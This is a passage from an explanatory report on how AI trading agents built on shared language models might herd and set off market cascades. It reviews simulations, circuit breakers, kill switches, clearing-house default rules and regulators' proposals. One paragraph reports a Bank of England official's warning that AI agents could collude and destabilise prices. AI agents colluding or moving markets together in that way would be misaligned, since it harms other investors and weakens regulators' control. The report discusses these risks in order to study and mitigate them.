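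Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, found something similar with the same three model families in a simulated share market. Their results show that the wording of news can affect how diverse a market is. When they added explanations to a factual announcement of job cuts, Mistral's share of the orders in that round rose from 17.5% to 57.4%, although it still made up a third of the agents. The group went from placing 54 more sell orders than buy orders to placing 55 more buy orders than sell orders.

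### Whether shared models decide alike

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between a share's price and its true value, then compared what was left.

If this remainder has variance σ² for each agent and an average correlation of ρ between agents, the average across N agents has variance

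(1 − ρ) × σ² / N + ρ × σ²

Adding agents shrinks the first term towards zero but doesn't change the second. Ross and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.021 for a single model and 0.010 for an unlimited number of them, which implies a correlation of about 0.48.

In a run where 3,000 investors each have a 50% chance of withdrawing, a correlation of that size would typically make the share that withdraws vary by about 35 percentage points, compared with less than 1 if they decided independently.

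More capable models were more alike, and models from the same provider were not significantly more alike than models from different providers. If this is right, using several providers will not help much. The evidence is limited because the 21 pairs compared come from only seven models. The models may also have agreed for good reasons, since the scenarios included price trends and analysts' views that a sensible trader would consider.

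Ross and colleagues also cite Kim and colleagues, who found roughly 60% agreement on incorrect answers among more than 350 language models and attributed it to shared architectures. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes coordination games by Ballestero and colleagues in which human players started to differ when rewarded for it, but language models remained similar.

Other experiments found a lot of disagreement between models. After the same announcement of a share issue, Li and Bandyopadhyay's all-Mistral markets produced only buy orders and their all-Qwen markets only sell orders. This supports the idea that agents sharing a model act alike, but counts against the idea that all language models do. Luna and DeepSeek also behaved very differently when prices fell in Wang and Saxena's tests.

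Agents that share a model can still disagree. In the ECB experiment, identical copies disagreed about whether to leave a fund, and *TrustTrade* (2026) reports that trading agents often made different decisions under identical market conditions. Li and Bandyopadhyay cite a finding by Hansen and Lee that language models herd less than human professionals did in an earlier version of the same experiment.

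The agents' instructions also affect how often the market crashes. When Wang and Saxena told DeepSeek's agents to act as five different kinds of investor, crashes after the false report fell from 92% of runs to 4% with 200 agents. With 400 agents, the market still crashed in every run. The new instructions also made some of Luna's agents sell as prices fell, which they had not done before.

DXRG's agents sometimes acted together in live markets. On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts in the first group bought the same token within one hour. Barton and colleagues also counted 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes. That threshold seems low for a group that made about 300,000 transactions in 21 days, or roughly 100 every ten minutes. Almost 93% of trades took place in five-minute periods with both buying and selling.

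These agents also shared an interface, so the common model may not explain why they acted together. The second group saw a list of the three assets that had risen most. The agents picked the third-ranked asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was just off the list, although market conditions for the two were similar. This is the best evidence from live prices that a shared display can influence many agents at once, as the shared menu did in Li's experiment.

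### Whether liquidity runs out

Similar decisions do harm only if the market cannot absorb them. Wang and Saxena found that in a market five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents to cause a crash in every run. That is about 1% of the more than 150,000 AI trading accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, but those accounts would all have to sell the same stock within a few minutes.

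Agreement can also make prices more accurate. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which a share's true value rose from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. As they replaced more of the random traders with language-model agents, the price stayed closer to the true value. The effect reversed when every agent read comments claiming that the reported value was 25–30% too high. With only these agents in the market, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders.

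Shared mistakes are therefore more dangerous than shared decisions. Liquidity is most likely to run out when agents make the same mistake and there is no better-informed trader with enough money to trade against them. Ross and colleagues' test included no such trader.

The reactions of different models can also offset each other. When Li and Bandyopadhyay reworded the announcement of the share issue, different models did most of the trading, but net selling rose only from 26 orders to 29.

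### Whether losses spread

Past crises show that losses spread once forced sales or withdrawals begin. It is less clear that a shared model would start those sales or withdrawals.

Kohli simulated AI agents that manage ordinary investors' savings. The simulation gives a formula for how many independent investors they amount to, however many clients they serve:

1 / ((1 − h) × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × H))

h is the share of an agent's view that comes from its own client's circumstances, and ρ is the share of the rest that all models have in common. H measures how concentrated the providers are, from near 0 for many small ones to 1 for a single one. With Kohli's estimates (h = 0.4, ρ = 0.48 and H = 0.66), the result is about 2. Even with an unlimited number of equal providers, it would be only 3.5.

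Yet concentration did not increase market-wide selling in the simulation. Acting on their shared opinions, the agents mostly moved money from one stock to another. The large falls came from automatic rules that cut risk when prices became volatile or a client had lost too much, and from trading that increased after big market moves. Spreading clients over more providers made almost no difference to those falls.

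This is good evidence that a shared model is not enough to cause a market-wide cascade, but the result depends on how Kohli represents opinions. If a widely used model began to rate shares in general poorly, its users might all move to cash instead of to other shares. Kohli also measures only price falls, not the losses to lenders that follow.

The last premise is most convincing when agents that share a model also have debts or automatic selling rules, because a shared loss can then start contagion.

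### The search for a real default

A limited search of research preprints found no documented case of an AI agent defaulting on a loan in a live lending market. The search did not cover news reports, court records or blockchain data, so it may have missed one.

There may also have been few opportunities for one. *From Risk to Rescue* (2026) notes that automation in crypto lending still mostly follows preset rules and that AI agents are only starting to appear there.

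The nearest case is DXRG's second group of agents, which traded perpetual futures with leverage between June and August 2026. Of the 6,400 positions that Barton and colleagues examined, 205 ended in liquidation, and these accounted for 74% of gross losses. Most of the accounts traded simulated money at live prices, so their liquidations could not push prices down or leave anyone unpaid.

Liquidation risk varied more with users' settings than with the model. Agents told to follow price trends and trade as often as possible held about 11% of the positions but accounted for 128 of the 205 liquidations. Trend-following agents set to trade less often had no liquidations in 411 positions.

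The agents also used about five times leverage whether the market was calm or volatile. Asking them to calculate how far the price could move before they were liquidated did not help. Those that did the calculation chose positions of the same size, and were liquidated more often than those that did not (5.8% against 1.2%).

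## Circuit breakers, kill switches and other ways to stop a cascade

Most safeguards against a financial cascade are older than AI agents. Exchanges pause trading after a large fall, brokers block orders that exceed set limits, and clearing houses hold money to cover a member's unpaid debts. Regulators have begun to discuss a switch that would stop trading across a whole market if AI agents went wrong, but so far it is only an idea.

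### Pauses after a large price fall

US exchanges introduced a circuit breaker for the whole share market in 1988, a year after a crash in which automatic formulas made the selling worse. The formulas managed $60–90 billion of shares and sold as prices fell, as Kohli notes. The current breaker compares the S&P 500 index with its previous close:

| Fall in the index | Effect |
|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes |
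| 13% | Trading stops for another 15 minutes |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day |

After 3:25 pm, only the 20% limit applies.

A pause in trading helps if buyers use the time to return, because each forced sale then moves the price less. The three funds in the August 2007 example had a forced-sale multiplier of 1.2, so each round of sales forced a larger one. If a pause doubled the number of buyers, the multiplier would drop to 0.6 and each round would be smaller than the last. If the buyers stayed away, the selling would continue where it had stopped, because a pause doesn't reduce anyone's debts.

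US exchanges began to pause trading in single shares in June 2010, a month after the Flash Crash, and replaced those rules with the current ones from 2013. For most of the day, the current rules bar trades in a large company's shares at prices more than 5% from the average of the previous five minutes. If the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds, every exchange pauses trading in the share for five minutes. These rules would have prevented the one-cent trades of the Flash Crash.

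Pauses in many individual securities can themselves disrupt trading. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. The value of an exchange-traded fund depends on the shares it holds, so traders who could not get prices for those shares were reluctant to buy the fund. Some funds fell much further in price than the shares they held.

China's market-wide circuit breaker took effect on 4 January 2016 and lasted four trading days. A 5% move in the CSI 300 share index paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended trading for the day. The index reached both limits on the first day. On 7 January it fell 5% within about a quarter of an hour of the opening, and its loss reached 7% a minute or two after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

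Many people blamed the *magnet effect*, in which traders hurry to sell because they expect a pause. Suppose an investor needs cash the same day and the index is down 5%. In China, a further fall of 2 percentage points would have locked the investor in until the next day, so it made sense to sell at once. In the United States, the second limit is 6 points below the first and stops trading for only 15 minutes.

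*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows in a theoretical model that a circuit breaker can lower prices and make them more volatile as the market nears the limit that triggers a halt, which makes a halt more likely. China's breaker halted trading on two days in January 2016, which fits this prediction, but two days of data are not enough to tell whether traders sold because they feared a halt or because of bad economic news.

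The US experience in March 2020 was better. The S&P 500 hit the 7% limit on four days but never reached the next limit, at 13%. A working group of exchanges and brokers later concluded that the pauses had calmed the market and found no significant magnet effect. However, three of the four pauses came within about five minutes of the opening, which left traders little time to rush to sell before trading stopped.

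### Stopping one firm's orders

The US market-access rule, which Knight Capital broke in 2012, requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. A broker's systems must block orders that would exceed a customer's credit limit or the broker's own capital limit, and orders that look like errors because of their price, size or repetition. The broker must control these checks itself, even if the customer's program generates the orders.

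EU law goes further and requires a kill switch. Since January 2018, it has required investment firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately, on every exchange they use. Firms must also know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order. Exchanges need a similar function, which they can use when a member asks for help or after suspending a member.

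These rules apply to regulated firms whatever kind of program they use, so they already cover AI agents at those firms, but not traders on offshore crypto exchanges. Cancelling orders also does not undo completed trades. At Knight, it would have stopped the losses from growing, but the firm would still have had to deal with the shares it had already bought and sold short.

### A clearing house and one trader's default

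A clearing house comes between the two sides of a trade and owes each of them what the other side owed. If one trader defaults, the other still gets paid. The clearing house covers the loss from these sources, in order:

1. The defaulter's margin.
2. The defaulter's contribution to a shared default fund.
3. Some of the clearing house's own money.
4. The other members' contributions to the fund.
5. Further payments from the surviving members, up to a limit.

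Nasdaq Clearing in Sweden had to use the first four in September 2018. Einar Aas, a Norwegian trader who was a member in his own name, had bet that the gap between Nordic and German electricity prices would narrow. On 10 September the gap widened by about 17 times its usual daily change. Aas could not meet his margin call. Nasdaq declared him in default the next day and auctioned his positions to other firms.

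The loss exceeded the money Aas had provided by €114 million. Nasdaq paid €7 million and the other members paid €107 million, about two-thirds of their default fund. The members had to refill the fund within days, but none of them failed. Sweden's financial regulator later fined Nasdaq Clearing 300 million kronor for breaking EU clearing rules.

At the Swedish clearing house, traders on the other side of Aas's bet kept all their gains, and members that had never traded with him helped cover his losses. On a crypto exchange that uses auto-deleveraging, some of those traders would have lost part of their profits.

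A clearing house could also have kept B and C from defaulting in the example of four lending agents, where A lost 60. If it cancelled out the debts between the agents, A would owe 100 and B would owe 10, while C would be due 10 and D 100. A could pay only 50, so the clearing house would be 50 short. B, C and D had combined equity of 55, so if they shared the loss in proportion to their equity, each would survive with a little left.

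Netting matters even more when defaults are costly. If A's default destroyed 10% of its assets, the others would have to cover 55, which would use up all their equity but still leave them able to pay their debts. Without the clearing house, all four agents defaulted and the total loss was 86.6 instead of 65. But if A had lost slightly more, B, C and D would all have become insolvent at the same time.

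### When margin calls spread the stress

Clearing houses protect themselves by asking for more margin when prices become volatile, which can force traders to sell. Suppose a trader holds a position of 1,000 with a margin of 5%, or 50. If the price falls by 4%, the trader loses 40 and has 10 of margin left. The position is now worth 960 and still needs a 5% margin, or 48, so the trader has to add 38.

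If the clearing house also raises its margin rate from 5% to 8%, the required margin is 76.8 and the trader has to add 66.8. A trader with 38 in cash can support a position of only 600 and has to sell 360, but wouldn't have had to sell anything at the old rate.

At the start of the pandemic, clearing houses' calls to cover daily losses peaked at about $140 billion on 9 March 2020, compared with about $25 billion on an average day in February. Over March, clearing houses also raised the margin they held against future losses by roughly $300 billion, according to a 2022 review by the Basel Committee and two other groups of regulators.

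Keeping margin requirements higher all the time would make these sudden increases smaller, but it would make trading more expensive in calm markets. Another option is to let people waive a demand. In January 2021, after a surge of trading in GameStop and a few other companies, the US clearing house for shares asked the broker Robinhood for about $3 billion before the market opened. The clearing house reduced the demand that morning, and Robinhood stopped its customers from buying those companies' shares for the day. An AI agent trading through Robinhood could have sold those shares but not bought them.

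### What regulators say about AI agents

The idea of a market-wide switch for AI agents comes from a June 2026 speech by Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said research could explore whether markets need guardrails, such as circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She said trading firms currently use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research.

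The research she meant is Project Logos, which the Bank is carrying out with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks. The project aims to find out which features of AI agents make them herd. It may also test whether giving agents public policy aims as well as profit would reduce herding. Breeden had told Parliament about this work in April, when a committee of MPs asked for AI-specific stress tests. She agreed such tests were useful and said the Bank was developing scenarios. A separate group of officials and firms is studying how AI could speed up contagion.

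Other officials have been more specific about the dangers than about the remedies. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, warned that AI agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten liquidity.

A week later, the committee discussed AI agents in payments and financial markets. According to the Bank of England's record of the meeting, agents could cause trouble even when they did what their owners wanted. If many reacted to the same news or incentives, they could move deposits or investments so quickly that firms and officials had less time to respond. The committee wanted each action to be traceable to the agent that took it, the person or firm it acted for and the permissions it had. It said the adequacy of system-level safeguards would need to be assessed,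 but did not mention a circuit breaker or a kill switch.

The Financial Stability Report published at the same time gave more prominence to other risks from AI. The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* describes its warnings about stretched share prices and the complex borrowing that pays for data centres. These could cause a shock that AI agents then make worse, but limits on trading agents would not prevent the initial shock.

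The measures are at very different stages:

| Measure | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| US trading pauses and checks on orders | In force |
| EU kill switches for trading firms and exchanges | In force |
| UK oversight of critical technology suppliers | In force |
| New UK reporting on firms' important suppliers | Starts on 18 March 2027 |
| Simulations of herding among AI agents | Under way |
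| Market-wide stop for faulty AI agents | An idea to explore |

Oversight of technology suppliers mainly protects against outages and cyber-attacks. The committee said this oversight would only partly address the risks of advanced AI.

### Who would press the switch

A firm can operate its own kill switch, but it is not obvious who would operate one for a whole market. An exchange could stop orders on its own systems, though it sees only part of the market. A regulator might see more, but it would have to decide within minutes whether agents were malfunctioning or reacting sensibly to bad news. That could be difficult, since Knight's technicians needed much of 45 minutes to understand a fault in their own software.

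Stopping only the agents that rely on one faulty model would be harder still. EU rules require firms to identify the algorithm behind an order, but not any outside model the algorithm uses. A company that provides a model over the internet could cut off its users, but this would also cut off hospitals and offices that had nothing to do with trading. Nobody could cut off the users of an open-weight model, because they can download it and run it on their own computers.

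An automatic trigger would be faster because it could respond to a large price fall without any diagnosis, as the exchange's five-second pause did in the Flash Crash. But it would also stop agents that were working properly, some of which might be buying. Removing them would leave fewer buyers just when sellers needed them most, much as happened when market-makers withdrew in August 2007 and October 2025.

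A kill switch can also leave an agent with an unhedged position. If an agent owns a token and the switch stops it just before it sells a futures contract as a hedge, the agent bears the full risk of the token. Stopping a liquidation program can leave a lender with bad debt, because the collateral may keep losing value until someone restarts the program.

One compromise is to let agents close existing positions but not open new ones. This would protect hedgers who want to exit and lenders who need to liquidate, but it would also allow the sales that cause a cascade. In Wang and Saxena's experiment, agents that already owned shares caused the crash by selling them after a false report, and this rule would have allowed all of those sales.

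Selling may also move to an exchange that is still open. When China's exchanges closed early in January 2016, futures on Chinese shares kept trading in Singapore. Suppose two exchanges have equal numbers of buyers, and the forced-sale multiplier is 0.8 when both are open. If one closes and all its sellers can move to the other, each sale moves the price there twice as much. The multiplier rises to 1.6, which makes a cascade possible on the exchange that stayed open.

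Traders whose tokens are locked in accounts at the closed exchange cannot move them, so the real effect would be smaller. US pauses limit the problem by applying to all stock exchanges at once, and the main futures exchange also stops trading in stock-index futures. Crypto exchanges have no equivalent rule, so a person or program with tokens in its own wallet can sell wherever trading is still open.

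### Automatic help from a central bank

Danielsson and Uthemann, who argue that AI will make crises faster, propose that a central bank announce in advance that it will lend or buy assets if conditions in a market become bad enough. The help would start automatically once conditions reached that point. Officials would also have their own AI systems, linked directly to those of private firms, to test how the firms' systems would react to stress.

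Officials now usually decide how to respond during the crisis. In September 2022, UK government bond prices fell sharply after the government announced large tax cuts. Pension funds that had borrowed against these bonds received demands for more collateral and sold bonds to meet them. The Bank of England stepped in five days after the announcement and eventually bought £19.3 billion of bonds. By comparison, Aave's main pool ran out of cash about two hours after the theft in April 2026.

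A credible promise might prevent a run without costing anything. Suppose a bond has fallen from its normal price of 100 to 92, and each agent expects the others to push it down to 80, so all of them have a reason to sell immediately. If a central bank has promised to buy any amount at 90, an agent that waits can lose only another 2 and has much less reason to hurry. Deposit insurance helps prevent bank runs in a similar way.

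Danielsson and Uthemann accept that traders could exploit such a promise. At a leverage of 5, a fund loses all its equity if prices fall by 20%. With a guaranteed floor at 90, it could raise its leverage to 10 without becoming more likely to go insolvent, so the promise would encourage the borrowing that makes forced sales dangerous.

The trigger could also use the wrong value for the asset. If new information means the bond is worth only 70, the central bank loses 20 on each one it buys at 90. It would be in the same position as the vaults that valued Stream's token at $1.26 after the fund had failed. A faulty data feed could cause the same kind of loss in seconds.

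These objections are stronger against automatic purchases than against automatic loans. A central bank could automatically lend for a day or two against good collateral, with each loan smaller than the collateral's market value, and leave people to decide whether to buy any assets. Borrowers would get cash quickly but still bear the first losses. Crypto lenders would probably gain nothing, because no central bank has promised to support them.

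### Making automated investors sell at different times

Making automated sales less alike in advance may be easier than stopping them once they have begun. Kohli tested this in the simulation of AI-managed savings described earlier. In the main version, the agents hold 5% of the share market.

Every day, each agent checks its client's risk. Half of them have a *volatility target*, which limits how much they keep in shares:

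fraction of the usual holding = target volatility / measured volatility, up to a maximum of 1

A client who normally has 60% of their savings in shares gets a volatility target of 12% a year. If measured volatility doubles from 12% to 24%, the agent sells half of the shares. Most agents use the same risk model, so they measure the same rise in volatility and sell together. In addition, 30% of agents halve their holdings when a client's savings fall more than 15% from their peak.

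Kohli measured the market falls that the agents caused over five days and took the size that only the worst 1% exceeded. It was 1.41% in the main version. He then changed one feature at a time:

| Change | Effect on the extreme falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers instead of one dominant provider | No measurable change |
| Spread each trade over five days | 24% smaller |
| Give agents different risk limits and measures of volatility | 52% smaller |
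| Cap agents' trading on days when they all trade the same way | 35% smaller |
| The last three together | 63% smaller |

When the agents' combined net orders pass 20% of the day's trading volume, the cap cuts them to 10%. The cap applied on about 15% of days when used alone, but on fewer than 1% when combined with the other two changes, because the agents then rarely reached the trigger. Clients did no worse, as far as Kohli could measure.

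The best remedy depended on which rule caused the selling. When every agent had a volatility target, giving agents different settings reduced extreme falls by 65%, while slowing their trading reduced them by only 19%. When every agent had a loss limit, slower trading reduced extreme falls by 34%, and different settings had little effect.

Using more AI providers did reduce the harm from a fault at one of them. When Kohli gave a provider serving 80% of agents five days of false bad news, the market fell by 1.05%. The same fault at one of ten equal providers lowered it by only 0.19%. Breeden thought a market-wide stop might be needed for this kind of fault, where a model is faulty.

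The combined changes worked about equally well under 14 other sets of assumptions, with reductions between 59% and 70%. Kohli also replayed the 2020 crash with agents holding 10% of the market. The agents deepened the crash by 8.6 percentage points without the changes and by 2.5 points with them, although the second figure is very uncertain and could be anywhere from zero to about 5 points.

The model's most important limitation here is that its clients do not borrow. An agent that takes five days to sell risks only its client's savings, but a lender that took five days to liquidate a loan could end up with bad debt. The case for slower selling therefore does not apply to lending pools or futures exchanges. The case for different settings applies better, since lenders could set different liquidation thresholds without any of them waiting longer than planned.

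The model also moves in one-day steps, which are too long to represent a crash like that of October 2025. Its agents follow fixed rules and do not consult language models, although Kohli based the similarity of their opinions on tests of real language models. The model has no traders who watch for large sales. If every agent spread its sales over five days, such traders could notice on the first day and sell ahead of the remaining sales, which would undo some of the benefit of selling gradually.

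Whoever applies the cap would need to know how much all the agents were trading in total, but firms keep their orders secret. Kohli suggests that each firm submit only a total, to which software adds random noise to protect individual clients. With 10 million clients, a cap based on these noisy totals worked as well as one based on exact figures. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered the cap on an extra 23% of days.
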